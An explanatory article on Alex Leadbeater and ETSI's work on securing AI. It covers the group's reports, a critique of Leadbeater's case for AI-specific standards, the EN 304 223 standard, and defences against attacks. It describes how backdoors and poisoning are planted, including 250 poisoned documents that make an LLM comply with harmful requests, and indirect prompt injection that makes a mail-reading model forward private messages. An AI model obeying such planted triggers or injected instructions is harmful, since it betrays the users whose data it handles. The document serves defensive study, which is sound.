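# Alex Leadbeater and ETSI on threats to AI systems and how to mitigate them

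## Leadbeater, the ETSI group and the attacks it set out to address

Alex Leadbeater is a telecommunications security specialist. From January 2020 to February 2023 he chaired the Industry Specification Group on Securing Artificial Intelligence (ISG SAI), a working group of the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). ETSI is a non-profit body with more than 900 members, and the European Union officially recognises it as a standards organisation. ISG SAI existed from 2019 to 2023 and wrote reports on how people can attack machine learning systems and how their builders can defend them.

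A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. An attacker can therefore also target the data, the learning process, and the finished model's answers to users. Leadbeater has publicly argued for AI-specific security standards for reasons like these.

### Leadbeater's roles

Leadbeater took a master's degree in electronic engineering at Warwick University, worked in satellite communications, and then spent many years at BT, the British telecommunications company. He was BT's Head of Global Obligations Futures and Standards when 6GWorld interviewed him as chair of ISG SAI for *The Common Ground of AI Ethics and Security Concerns*. He chaired several groups at once. KNect365's *Alex Leadbeater*, a speaker profile from his BT years, lists him as chair of ETSI's technical committee on cyber security (TC CYBER) and of its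 security group for network functions virtualisation, which means running in software what telephone networks used to do in dedicated equipment.

He left BT in January 2023 for the GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, where he is Technical Security Director according to his ETSI page, *Alex Leadbeater*. He still chairs TC CYBER, according to an ETSI flyer (2026), and ETSI names him as chair of the programme committee for its 2025 security conference. ETSI (2025) made him a Fellow in March 2025, mentioning his work on AI security, TC CYBER and virtualisation. The AI group has had a different chair since 2023.

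### The group, from 2019 to its successor

ETSI (2019) announced ISG SAI on 1 October 2019. The founding members included BT, Telefónica, the equipment maker Huawei, the consultancy Cadzow Communications, and the British government's cyber security authority, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Their initial concern went beyond hacking to the possibility that autonomous machines might make decisions that harm the people relying on them, either by design or because somebody meant harm. ETSI thought such machines required a fresh look at the usual security routine of identifying, protecting, detecting and responding.

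The founders set three aims. The first was to secure AI from attack, where AI is the component that needs defending. The second was to mitigate malicious AI, where AI is the problem or makes a conventional attack more effective. The third was to use AI to improve security measures against other threats.

The members first had to agree on their terms. At the launch, ETSI acknowledged that there was no common understanding of what counts as an attack on AI, or of how one arises and spreads. The first three projects were therefore an ontology of threats to align the vocabulary, a report on where training data comes from, and a Problem Statement to set the scope of later work. The Problem Statement was modelled on ETSI's earlier security problem statement for network functions virtualisation, so Leadbeater probably knew the format well.

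The group first met on 23 October 2019. At its second meeting, in January 2020, the members appointed Leadbeater as chair, with Kate Reed of the NCSC and Tieyan Li of Huawei as vice chairs. They also discussed the group's programme, which now also included a mitigation report and work on security testing. In the announcement by ETSI (2020), Leadbeater called AI security "a vital topic that affects many stakeholders".

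Scott Cadzow of Cadzow Communications was elected to succeed Leadbeater at the group's 17th meeting in February 2023 (ETSI, 2023). That October, in *The Challenge of Standards for Securing AI*, Cadzow (2023) looked back on the group's four years in "a pre-standards role" and said that it would close. ETSI's directives bar Industry Specification Groups from work that falls under a standardisation request from the European Commission, and ETSI wanted to be able to answer such requests, including any that might follow from the EU's AI Act (ETSI, 2023). The group was replaced by a technical committee, TC SAI, which does not face that restriction. TC SAI held its first meeting on 4 December 2023, elected Cadzow and inherited the old group's work programme (ETSI, 2023).

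By May 2025 the change had not brought ETSI the invitation it had hoped for to work on the AI Act request, as Cadzow noted in *A view from ETSI TC SAI* (2025). The committee went on to write requirements as well as reports. These requirements include EN 304 223, a European Standard on baseline cyber security for AI, which techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) dates to December 2025.

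### What a Group Report is

The ISG SAI documents that matter most here are Group Reports. ETSI's *Understanding standards* defines a Group Report as a document that contains only informative elements and needs approval from an Industry Specification Group. Technical requirements go in Group Specifications, so a company cannot comply with or breach a Group Report.

These reports also present the group's views, which are not necessarily Leadbeater's own. The disclaimer in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2020) attributes the text to the members who took part in the group, and not necessarily to the whole ETSI membership. It names no individual author. The group brought together network operators, a Chinese equipment maker and a British security agency, and a text they could all approve may differ from what any one of them would have written alone. The text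 doesn't show which sentences Leadbeater, as chair, drafted, argued for or merely accepted. His own views appear in interviews, slides under his name and statements to the press.

The table gives the main reports in order of first publication. The details of the reissues come from Cadzow.

| Report | First published | Chair at the time | Reissue by TC SAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem Statement (GR SAI 004) | December 2020 | Leadbeater | TR 104 221, January 2025 |
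| Mitigation Strategy Report (GR SAI 005) | March 2021 | Leadbeater | TR 104 222, July 2024 |
| Data Supply Chain Security (GR SAI 002) | August 2021 | Leadbeater | TR 104 048, January 2025 |
| The Role of Hardware in Security of AI (GR SAI 006) | March 2022 | Leadbeater | None in Cadzow's list of May 2025 |
| Explicability and Transparency of AI Processing (GR SAI 007) | March 2023 | Cadzow | TS 104 224, by May 2025 |

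The explicability report came out only weeks after the handover, so presumably much of the work on it was done during Leadbeater's time. It is the only one of the five to be reissued as a Technical Specification (TS), which can set requirements. The other reissues are Technical Reports (TR).

### Eight stages and three properties

During training, developers run a model repeatedly over example data and adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until the results are accurate enough. During inference, the finished model takes new inputs and produces outputs for users.

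The group sorted harms as security engineers have long done, by the property damaged: confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can access information. Integrity means that information and the methods for processing it are accurate and complete. Availability means that authorised users can access and use the system on demand. The Problem Statement describes securing AI systems as ensuring these three properties "throughout their lifecycle", and the group divided the life cycle of a machine-learning system into eight stages.

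In the first stage, data acquisition, developers collect data from cameras, phones, medical devices, trading platforms or log files. The risk is to the data's integrity, which an attacker can damage by inserting bad data, but careless collection can damage it just as well. In the second stage, data curation, developers clean, merge, convert and label the data. Integrity is again at risk because a model trained on wrong labels learns something false.

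The group found no security problems specific to machine learning in the next two stages, model design and software build. That seems too generous, because many developers start from a model that somebody else has trained, which is a design choice. The group itself warned that a model can inherit hidden behaviour from the one it learns from, but it covered that danger under training instead.

Training is the fifth stage and, in the group's judgement, the most critical, because it establishes how the system will behave. All three properties are at risk. The group illustrates the threat to availability, the least obvious of the three, with "denial of features". In this attack, someone who knows which characteristics of the data carry the most weight in a clustering model reverses those weights, so that the model no longer takes proper account of the most important characteristics.

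Developers test the model on data they have held back from training. The risk at this stage is to availability, because a model that fails on inputs the tests did not cover no longer delivers the service its users expect. Checking every possible input is often infeasible, so the group wanted standards for adversarial testing, a deliberate search for inputs that cause failure, and for formal verification, which aims to prove that a model meets its specification.

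Deployment again puts all three properties at risk, this time from anyone who can reach the system. A trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area of a processor, protects the core of a system better than a general-purpose chip does but may be slower. Updates, the last stage, put both integrity and availability at risk because new parameters can poison a previously sound system or activate a backdoor that has been dormant since training.

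When TC SAI reissued the document as ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025), it added a ninth stage, "Results", between deployment and updates. The table of risks still has eight rows, and the rows for design and build still read "Generic issues only".

### Five kinds of attack

Poisoning is tampering with the training data or the learning process so that the resulting model performs badly or as the attacker wants. The group described three routes, one of which is poisoning the data set by adding false or mislabelled examples while the data is being acquired or curated. Defenders struggle to spot these examples because training sets are large and often come from many places.

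Algorithm poisoning takes place during training. The group's example is federated learning, in which several parties each train a model on their own private data and a coordinator combines the models into one. No party has to reveal its data, but a hostile party can manipulate its own contribution to corrupt the combined model. In model poisoning, the attacker replaces the deployed model's files with others, much as in a conventional break-in. This is hard to reconcile with a remark elsewhere in the Problem Statement that poisoning requires action only in the training phase.

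In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot on social media to learn from conversation. Within hours, internet trolls had used bad data to manipulate it into posting highly offensive messages. The group discussed the episode under bias, although it fits the definition of poisoning rather well.

A backdoor attack plants hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. For example, an attacker could add photographs of various people to a face-recognition lock's training set, all wearing the same unusual pair of glasses and all labelled as the building's manager. The lock would work normally in tests but later open for anyone wearing the glasses. The group distinguishes backdoors from plain poisoning because the attacker has to act twice, planting the pattern in training and showing the trigger in deployment. A backdoor can come from poisoned data or through transfer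 learning, in which developers build a new "student" model on an existing "teacher" model. If the teacher has a backdoor, the student can inherit it.

Evasion requires no access to training. The attacker gives a model already in use an adversarial example, an input altered, often slightly, so that the model produces a wrong output. The group cites a 2018 conference paper by Eykholt and colleagues, who showed that a small change to a traffic sign can completely alter how a vision system interprets it. Evasion is awkward for defenders because nothing in the system has broken. As ETSI put it, the system "simply behaves as it should", and the attacker controls the output through the input.

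The other two attacks extract information from the system. For these, it matters how much the attacker already knows, and the group distinguished three levels. An attacker with full knowledge understands the inputs, outputs and internal design. One with partial knowledge has a limited understanding of the design, and one with zero knowledge sees only the inputs and outputs.

That can be enough for model theft, which is copying a model's parameters or imitating its behaviour through queries. In 2016 researchers from Cornell Tech, EPFL in Switzerland and the University of North Carolina used such an attack to effectively reproduce the functionality of machine-learning systems. The attack takes place in deployment, when the model is answering questions. The Problem Statement classes it as "reverse engineering", while later ETSI reports use the term model stealing.

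Data extraction uses a deployed model's outputs to learn about the data behind it. One form is membership inference, in which an attacker holds a record and works out whether it was in the training set. If the model was trained on patient records from a single clinic, confirming that a person's record was in the training set reveals that they were a patient there. Another form is model inversion, in which the attacker works backwards from a prediction to the input that produced it.

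In a third form, the attacker adds synthetic examples to the training set before the model is trained, choosing labels that encode pieces of the original data. After the model has learned these examples and is in use, the attacker submits the same synthetic inputs and recovers the private data from its answers, without knowing the model's parameters.

### How real the attacks were

The group wrote in 2020 that many theoretical attacks were "of academic interest only", because potential attackers lacked either the motivation or the reward. Its chapter on real-world attacks supports this, as it gives little evidence of attacks on AI outside a laboratory. The entry on ad-blockers rests on researchers' demonstrations against eight classifiers, and the one on disguised malware mostly describes a new detector. The other four, on deepfakes, handwriting, voices and imitated conversation, are about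 what people can do with AI and barely cover attacks on it.

The caution no longer holds as a general statement. ETSI's *Technical Committee (TC) Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI) Activity Report 2023* still called real-world examples "less common". By January 2025, ETSI had rewritten the same point in the Problem Statement to say that practical attacks are "increasingly" being observed, though its examples, generative AI and deepfakes, are again mostly cases of attackers using AI.

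## Leadbeater's case that AI needs its own security standards

Leadbeater made most of his public case early in 2021, just after the Problem Statement came out. In ETSI's announcement of the report on 13 January (ETSI, 2021), he said there was plenty of discussion about AI ethics "but none on standards around securing AI", and that automated networks that run on AI were making such standards critical. He argued the point at length in an undated article for New Electronics, where he writes about the January release as past and the Mitigation Strategy Report, published that March, as still to come. His interview with 6GWorld is also from 2021, since the interviewer says the Problem Statement came out "earlier this year".

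He seems to have made no dated public statement on AI security since then. HardenStance's *Taking Stock of Telco Security* (2025) reports that he asked the NCSC's chief technology officer for a grade on cybersecurity at Mobile World Congress in March 2025, but the subject was telecoms. In Cybersecurity Magazine's undated *Interview with Alex Leadbeater, Chair of TC Cyber at ETSI*, he calls ETSI's group the only one then looking at underlying AI security, so the interview probably dates from the group's early years.

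### A gap in the standards

In New Electronics, Leadbeater began with European Commission surveys from 2018 and 2019, which found more than 200 organisations working on AI but only one specifically addressing its security. He expected AI to spread into everything from small connected devices to cloud servers, and cited market forecasts of up to 50% growth a year. He concluded that it was already time to deal with security.

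In March 2023 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC were still at the preparatory stage with their guidance on security threats to AI systems, according to *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a study for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. This gap is only a problem if existing standards are inadequate for AI.

Three weeks after the ETSI announcement, Leadbeater wrote in *Vision of the Future* (2021), his slides for a panel on security certification, that the answer "is not always more standards". He asked whether existing standards could provide the framework for new areas, and listed AI security among the fields where standards bodies duplicated work or coordinated it poorly. His case for separate AI standards therefore depends on showing that AI differs from other technology in ways that existing security standards don't handle.

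### More places to attack

Leadbeater writes in New Electronics that a traditionally developed system generally needs protection only once it is in service. Attackers can reach an AI system much earlier by poisoning its data sources, and can still manipulate its inputs once it is running. They can also tailor an attack to how the system learns, for instance to whether its training data has labels.

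Leadbeater understates the risk to ordinary software here. In December 2020, weeks before the article, investigators revealed that hackers had inserted malicious code into updates of SolarWinds' network-management software before the company sent them to customers. AI adds another risk through its training data. If developers collect that data from public sources, an attacker can influence the product without breaking into the company that makes it.

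### Serial networks and parallel AI

Leadbeater's most general argument is that AI systems are structured differently from networks. Networks "operate in an inherently serial, linear way", he writes, and engineers have built network protections to match. AI systems are "much more parallel in nature", so threats show up differently, and "directly porting" existing measures would not protect them adequately. He doesn't explain what he means by "parallel".

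If he means computation, the contrast doesn't support his case. A neural network performs many calculations at once, but so does the server behind a busy website, and ordinary security is still useful for websites.

He may instead mean the routes by which an attacker gets in. Traffic enters a network at known points and passes through a chain of devices, so a defender can put a checkpoint on the path. An AI system takes in training data, feedback and user inputs, and no single checkpoint covers all of them. This reading fits what he told 6GWorld, that data sources, models, algorithms and feedback loops are layers with complications that traditional IT systems lack. The point is sensible, but it largely repeats the one about the life cycle, and it isn't unique to AI. He told Cybersecurity Magazine that the days of defending networks with firewalls around the edges were ending because of the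 changing complexity of network services in general.

Leadbeater supported his case better in a passing remark to 6GWorld that AI security has no equivalent of "walks like a duck, quacks like a duck, it's a duck". He presumably meant that defenders have no simple test for recognising a threat. Antivirus software can look for the signature of a known virus, but a photograph with a few altered pixels looks like any other photograph.

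### Recovery, reward and AI against AI

Leadbeater writes in New Electronics that operators seldom back up an AI system or roll it back after an attack that locks everyone out, and that it may not be possible to switch one off "in the traditional sense". He gives no example of either problem. Engineers can back up a trained model as easily as any other set of files, but it is hard to know which copy is clean. If a model keeps learning while in use, last week's version may already have learned from poisoned data. Bezombes and colleagues say such systems are easy to poison because developers struggle to check the quality of incoming data in real time. An AI system is harder to switch off when other services depend on it, but the same is true of a bank's payment software.

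In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards for good results and penalties for bad ones. Leadbeater calls the concept of reward "entirely subjective and therefore prone to abuse". "Entirely" is too strong, since a chess program can be rewarded simply for winning. But if the reward comes from users' ratings, anyone who submits ratings helps to decide what the system learns. The group's Problem Statement describes reinforcement learning but no attack on the reward, so Leadbeater went further than his group did.

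Leadbeater also thought criminals would inevitably use AI, leading to an "unseen battle" between attacking and defending systems. Attackers might use AI to probe another system for weaknesses, analyse its encryption or make brute-force guessing more intelligent, while defenders might use it to spot attacks sooner, much as antivirus software does. He told 6GWorld that the contest is uneven because browser vendors disclose some of how their blocking tools work for the sake of transparency, and attackers feel no duty to do the same. Criminals' use of AI is a good reason to expect more attacks, but it only weakly supports the case for separate AI standards, because an AI-driven attack can just as well hit an ordinary server.

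He also told Cybersecurity Magazine that an attacker who compromises a single user can do relatively limited damage, but that if somebody hacks an AI algorithm with access to everything, "nothing is potentially more catastrophic". The danger he describes comes more from the AI's access than from its ability to learn. Compromising an administrator's account with the same access would also be serious, although an AI system could use that access across many services at once.

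### Ethics and "assured trust underneath"

In January 2021, Leadbeater complained that ethics was getting all the attention. In the 6GWorld interview, he described security as a hidden layer on which ethics rests. He said people notice when a chatbot turns "accidentally racist", and he attributed such failures to poor security or missing feedback loops. To ensure that an AI system acts ethically and that nobody can manipulate it, he said, "ultimately you have to have some form of assured trust underneath".

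This claim is hard to dispute when it comes to manipulation, because careful ethical design does little good if an attacker can retrain the system. But a secure system can still behave badly. Kathleen Walch, an analyst at the AI research firm Cognilytica, gave 6GWorld the example of a lending system that nobody had attacked, but that favoured people born in even-numbered years because of a meaningless pattern in its data.

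ETSI drew the same distinction in the Problem Statement, writing that bias is not necessarily a security issue and that ethical concerns have no direct bearing on confidentiality, integrity or availability. Security can also depend on ethical safeguards. Bezombes and colleagues point out that human oversight, usually thought of as an ethical safeguard, also helps operators notice abnormal behaviour caused by a cyberattack.

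### How different the attacks are

In the two 2021 texts, Leadbeater names three threats to AI systems: poisoned data, manipulated inputs and corrupted feedback, which includes abused rewards. All three damage integrity. He does not discuss model theft or data extraction, which the ETSI reports cover. Both would have strengthened his case, because an attacker can carry out either through ordinary queries.

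Evasion attacks are the best evidence for his claim that AI threats are different. A conventional intruder gets in without permission or exploits a flaw that a programmer can fix. An evasion attack can come from an ordinary customer who submits an ordinary-looking image. Passwords don't stop it because the customer is allowed in, and there is no faulty line of code to patch.

Ordinary programs face malicious inputs too. For example, a badly written website may pass text from a form to its database, which runs the text as a command. The programmer can write and enforce a rule that separates data from commands, but nobody knows how to write an equally exact rule for which images show a stop sign.

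The Problem Statement also contains arguments against Leadbeater's view. The group found only generic issues in model design and software build, and it compared model replacement to a traditional cyber-attack. It also wanted developers to treat ordinary software vulnerabilities in AI "in the same way as for any software system", and to take the same care over upgrades as over any change to a deployed system.

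That still leaves six of the eight life-cycle stages with problems specific to machine learning, which seems to support Leadbeater's case. But the group had decided to consider only challenges specific to machine learning, so its table doesn't show how much of the total risk comes from ordinary attacks, such as stealing an administrator's password. Bezombes and colleagues note in a footnote that attacks not specific to AI could do even more severe damage.

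### "Inherently secure" applications

Leadbeater claims in New Electronics that if engineers understand how to build a trusted AI solution, any application built on it "will be inherently secure", regardless of what the AI is used for.

Taken literally, this is wrong, because the lower layer does not stop a company from giving a well-protected model access to every customer record and connecting it to a public website. Nor does it stop the company from using the model for a task that its makers never tested.

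The strongest reading of Leadbeater's case is that many applications rely on the same few components, such as a training process, a model or a chip. If specialists secure these once, every application that uses them inherits the protection, much as websites rely on common encryption software instead of writing their own. That would explain why Leadbeater wanted standards for the technology rather than for each use of it. His slides in *Vision of the Future* support this reading, since they give the AI group as an example of "substrate agnostic" certification.

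Even this version has limits, and Leadbeater knew of some, since the same slides include the line "one size does not fit all". Bezombes and colleagues argue that choosing suitable measures requires analysing the particular system, because the attacks depend largely on the application or field. Shared foundations can also spread faults, since a backdoor in one popular model can pass to every model that developers build from it. This is close to the catastrophe that Leadbeater described to Cybersecurity Magazine.

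### ENISA's starting point

In the ENISA study, Bezombes and colleagues started from the opposite position. They argued that AI is "in its essence software", so what applies to software can apply to AI with adequate guidance. They pointed to ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 on information security management and ISO 9001 on quality management.

Their main example is data poisoning. Software quality standards already deal with data manipulation but don't mention poisoning by name. Guidance could explain that poisoning is a form of manipulation, so existing measures work against it, "at least to some extent".

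They were frank about where this approach runs out:

- An organisation can comply with ISO/IEC 27001 as a whole, which leaves open whether a particular AI system is secure.
- Opaque models make the usual quality checks harder.
- Existing standards don't fully address where data and AI components came from and how they have changed since, even though developers often reuse other people's work.
- Machine-learning systems make some mistakes by design, accept too many possible inputs for exhaustive testing and may react strongly to tiny changes. It is therefore hard to tell whether a failure is an accident or an attack.
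- Research on adversarial examples and poisoning was still moving, and its results were often not comparable, so nobody could yet write a complete standard.

Leadbeater and the ENISA study disagree less than they seem to. He objected to "directly porting" old measures, and the study would port them only with guidance. Both approaches lead to new documents about AI, but they begin in different places. Leadbeater described his group as "going back to the start" to examine AI from the bottom up, while the study would begin with existing standards and fill the gaps. The study also had a tie to Leadbeater's group, since Cadzow, one of its three authors, had taken over the group the month before.

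ENISA's approach seems the better supported of the two. It accounts for the ordinary risks and still allows for new work on evasion, where Leadbeater's case is strongest.

### What ETSI eventually required

ETSI's later standard takes a similar middle course. It builds on guidelines from the NCSC and its American counterpart CISA, and on a British government code of practice, as techUK explains. In April 2025 ETSI (2025) announced a Technical Specification, TS 104 223, with 13 principles divided into 72 smaller ones. This became EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which ETSI adopted as a European Standard on 8 December 2025. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards.

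ETSI defines AI security in the standard as "a subset of cybersecurity", but also says AI needs special focus because it differs from traditional software. The 13 principles reflect both views, and the table separates what a security team would expect for any software from what is specific to AI.

| Principle | Ordinary security practice | Particular to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Awareness | Staff training and security bulletins | Training on AI threats |
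| 2. Secure design | Risk assessment, supplier checks, limited permissions | Resistance to adversarial attacks; records of models, data sets and prompts |
| 3. Threats and risks | Regular threat modelling | Poisoning, model inversion and membership inference |
| 4. Human responsibility | Checks that the specified controls exist | Outputs that people can assess |
| 5. Assets | Inventory, version control, recovery plans | Recovery from attacks on AI; protection of model parameters |
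| 6. Infrastructure | Access control, separate environments, vulnerability disclosure | Query limits against reverse engineering and rapid poisoning |
| 7. Supply chain | Secure supply-chain processes | Fresh evaluation of released models before use |
| 8. Documentation | Records of design and maintenance | Origin of training data; log of changes to prompts |
| 9. Testing | Security tests before release | Checks on whether outputs reveal the model or its data |
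| 10. Communication | User guidance and help after incidents | Notice that user data may go into retraining |
| 11. Updates | Patches and contingency plans | New tests after a major update, as for a new model |
| 12. Monitoring | Logs and anomaly detection | Data drift, poisoning, the model's internal states |
| 13. Disposal | Secure deletion | Deletion of training data and models |

Most of these principles would still make sense without the right-hand column. Principle 8 is the clearest exception, because ordinary software has no training data to trace. ETSI warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It recommends that they record the web address and date of the data they collect, so they can check later whether a reported attack affected them. Principle 4 is also more specific to AI than most, although Bezombes and colleagues note that general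 security standards already include human oversight.

ETSI also addressed Leadbeater's concern about recovery. It requires operators to adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI, and recommends that they make sure they can restore "a known good state".

The standard gives less support to his talk of inherent security. ETSI cautions that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after operators apply controls. This is also hard to reconcile with Cadzow's statement in ETSI (2026), the announcement of the standard, that organisations could have "full confidence" in AI systems that are secure by design.

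Some threats in the newer documents are missing from the 2020 Problem Statement. Bezombes and colleagues mention "sponge" examples, inputs that an attacker designs to make a model compute for so long that other users can't get an answer. The Problem Statement's life cycle also stops at updates, so it has no stage for disposing of old models and data.

The most important addition is indirect prompt injection, a better example for Leadbeater's case than any he had in 2021. A prompt is the input, often text, that directs a model's response. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that a model will later read for someone else. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's text together and may follow both. As in an evasion attack, the attacker doesn't have to break into the system, but may gain much more than a wrong label. For example,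 a model with access to a mailbox could forward private messages.

The ETSI standard mentions indirect prompt injection only in its introduction, not in its provisions. Developers have to rely on broader requirements: to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks, to sanitise inputs and to limit permissions. Sanitising inputs against this attack is difficult because a malicious instruction can be an ordinary sentence. Limiting permissions, one of the oldest rules in conventional security, at least reduces the damage.

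## The Mitigation Strategy Report

A requirement to withstand adversarial attacks does not specify how developers should meet it. ISG SAI had surveyed the available methods in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Mitigation Strategy Report* (2021), more than four years before the European Standard. Its members drafted the report between April 2020 and February 2021. ETSI (2021) announced it that May, arguing that widespread use of AI would depend on a common understanding of threats and mitigations.

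### How the group sorted the defences

The group sorted defences by the attack they address, and then by whether they change the model. Model enhancement mitigations alter the model's parameters, structure or training procedure, while model-agnostic mitigations work on its inputs, its outputs or users' access to it.

| Attack | Defences that change the model | Defences that leave it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
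| Poisoning | Better data quality; data sanitisation; blocking poison during training | Combining the outputs of several models |
| Backdoor | Better data quality; data sanitisation; finding triggers in training data; model repair | Finding or deactivating triggers in inputs; detecting backdoored models |
| Evasion | Data preprocessing; model hardening; robustness evaluation | Detecting adversarial examples; restoring inputs or outputs |
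| Model theft | Watermarking | Query limits; detecting theft; obscuring outputs; fingerprinting |
| Data extraction | Removing private detail from training data; training with privacy | Query limits; obscuring confidence scores |

Some of the classifications seem inconsistent. The group listed robustness evaluation among the defences that change the model, then noted that evaluation does not change it. It also listed better data quality as a defence against backdoors in that category, but described the same measure as model-agnostic in the text.

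The two columns are meant to show an operator what is still possible once a model is in service. ETSI wrote that where nobody can update a deployed model, "model-enhancement mitigations are the only mitigations possible", but this seems to be the wrong way round. The group defines these as defences that require changing the model, so an operator who can't update it is left with the model-agnostic ones, such as a filter on inputs. The group may have meant that developers should harden a model before release if they won't be able to change it later. That is good advice, but hardening still wouldn't be the only option.

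TC SAI reissued the document as ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) without correcting the sentence, which appears word for word above the same table. The committee did edit the surrounding passage, adding that the listed approaches can help to prevent, detect and respond to attacks.

### Poisoning and the data supply chain

ETSI expected ordinary testing to reveal poisoning if the data changes little over time, developers rarely retrain the model, and the test set is large and representative. Testing each category separately helps to expose an attack that damages only one. Spam filters and malware scanners are harder to protect because they have to keep learning from material that attackers send. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST, mentions attackers who sent millions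 of emails to poison Gmail's spam filter.

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (2021) covers one defence, which is to protect data on its way to the developer. The supplier computes a hash of the data, a short string that changes if the data changes, and signs it digitally. The recipient checks the signature, computes the hash again and compares the two. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on training sets that are lists of web addresses, in which the attacker buys some of the domains and replaces their content. A published hash would stop this attack by revealing that the content had changed.

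A hash shows only that the data has not changed since the supplier signed it, so data poisoned before then will pass. To check the whole chain, a customer would have to repeat the training from the raw data, with the same settings and random seeds. ETSI acknowledged that this can take a lot of time and computing power and suggested it for high-risk applications. In 2021 the group had found no published case in which a compromised data supply chain did substantial real-world damage, but it warned that such attacks are hard to detect.

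Developers use data sanitisation to look for bad data after it has arrived. In a method called "reject on negative impact", the developer trains the model with and without a data point, compares the results and discards the point if it makes the model worse. Testing 10,000 points this way takes about 10,000 retrainings, which would take more than a year at an hour each.

A later method clusters the points by provenance (where they came from) and tests each cluster as a whole. With 100 clusters of 100 points each, this would take about 100 retrainings, or roughly four days. The number of retrainings falls by a factor equal to the average cluster size.

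The method that takes less computation assumes that the records of origin exist and are correct, and that poisoned points tend to come from the same place. The second assumption holds if an attacker has corrupted one supplier, but fails if the attacker puts a single bad point into each of the 100 clusters. Every cluster is then 99% sound, and the developer keeps the poisoned points because discarding any cluster would probably do more harm than good.

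Both methods also assume that poison visibly lowers the model's performance. In its data report, the ETSI group went further and stated that poisoned points must lie outside the typical expected inputs to be effective. This claim is too strong. Vassilev and colleagues describe "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker controls the examples but somebody else labels them. They also cite a proof-based argument that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data.

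### Finding and removing backdoors

With STRIP, a detection method in ETSI's survey, the defender makes many heavily altered copies of an input, for instance by blending a photograph with other photographs, and records the model's output for each. The outputs vary widely if the original photograph has no trigger, but the model keeps outputting "manager" if it shows the glasses that trigger the face-recognition lock. The defender measures this variation as entropy, which is zero when all the outputs are the same, and treats low entropy as a warning.

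STRIP needs no access to the model's parameters and can run while the model is in use. It assumes that a trigger still works after the input is altered. The group noted that this is not always true, and if blending destroys the trigger, the model's answers would vary as much as they do for a clean input.

Neural Cleanse is a method for repairing a model that has a backdoor. For each possible answer, the defender finds the smallest pattern that would make the model give that answer to other inputs. Most answers need a large pattern, but one with a backdoor should need only a small one, because the attacker has already built a shortcut to it. The defender then retrains the model on purified data so that it unlearns the shortcut.

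This works only if the trigger is smaller than the typical pattern for the other answers, and it fails when triggers vary in size. Vassilev and colleagues add that most backdoor defences were built for image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns. Newer triggers can spread across a whole image or change with the input.

### 250 documents

The group's survey left open how much poisoned data an attacker needs. Research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, had often expressed this amount as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that bigger models would be safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

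The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

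Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. An earlier study had assumed a share of 0.1%, which would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length. Anyone could write 250 web pages, but an attacker would still have to get them into the training set.

Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and a filter might well catch pages of random text. But Souly and colleagues also poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The trigger then made the model comply with such requests, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share of the training data.

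These results weaken the case for sanitisation, because Vassilev and colleagues report that it works best when the attacker controls a relatively large part of the data. Retraining a large language model even 100 times to test clusters would be prohibitively expensive, and a well-made backdoor would leave the model's normal performance intact anyway.

Evidence is mixed on whether further training can remove a backdoor. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, then continued training on clean data. The backdoor slowly weakened, which gives some support to the ETSI group's advice to retrain on clean data. However, Vassilev and colleagues cite backdoors that survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training.

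### Evasion

For a model *f* and an input *x* that it classifies correctly, an adversarial example is an input *x′* within distance ε of *x* for which *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*). For an image, the distance could be the largest change to any single pixel, with ε small enough that a person wouldn't notice the difference.

The group considered adversarial training one of the most prominent defences. Developers generate adversarial examples, label them correctly and train the model on them. In the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues published in 2018, the developer looks for the parameters θ that solve

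$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here *y* is the correct label, *L* is the loss (a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse), and 𝔼 is the average over the data. The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the *x′* within reach that causes the highest loss. The outer part is the developer's problem of choosing parameters that keep this worst-case loss as low as possible.

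Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent, which changes the input in small steps that raise the loss and pulls it back whenever the total change exceeds ε. With ten such steps, each round of training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual. The trained model resists attacks fairly well, even from attackers who know about the defence, but ETSI warned that this is not sufficient for some applications. Vassilev and colleagues add that the training usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

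Adversarial training gives no proof that a better attack will fail. Certified robustness proves that no adversarial example exists within a certain distance of a particular input *x*. Exact methods use a solver that either finds a counterexample or proves there is none, but they work only for small networks. Approximate methods can handle larger networks because they replace the network with a simpler description that is easier to check, but they sometimes fail to certify an input that is actually safe.

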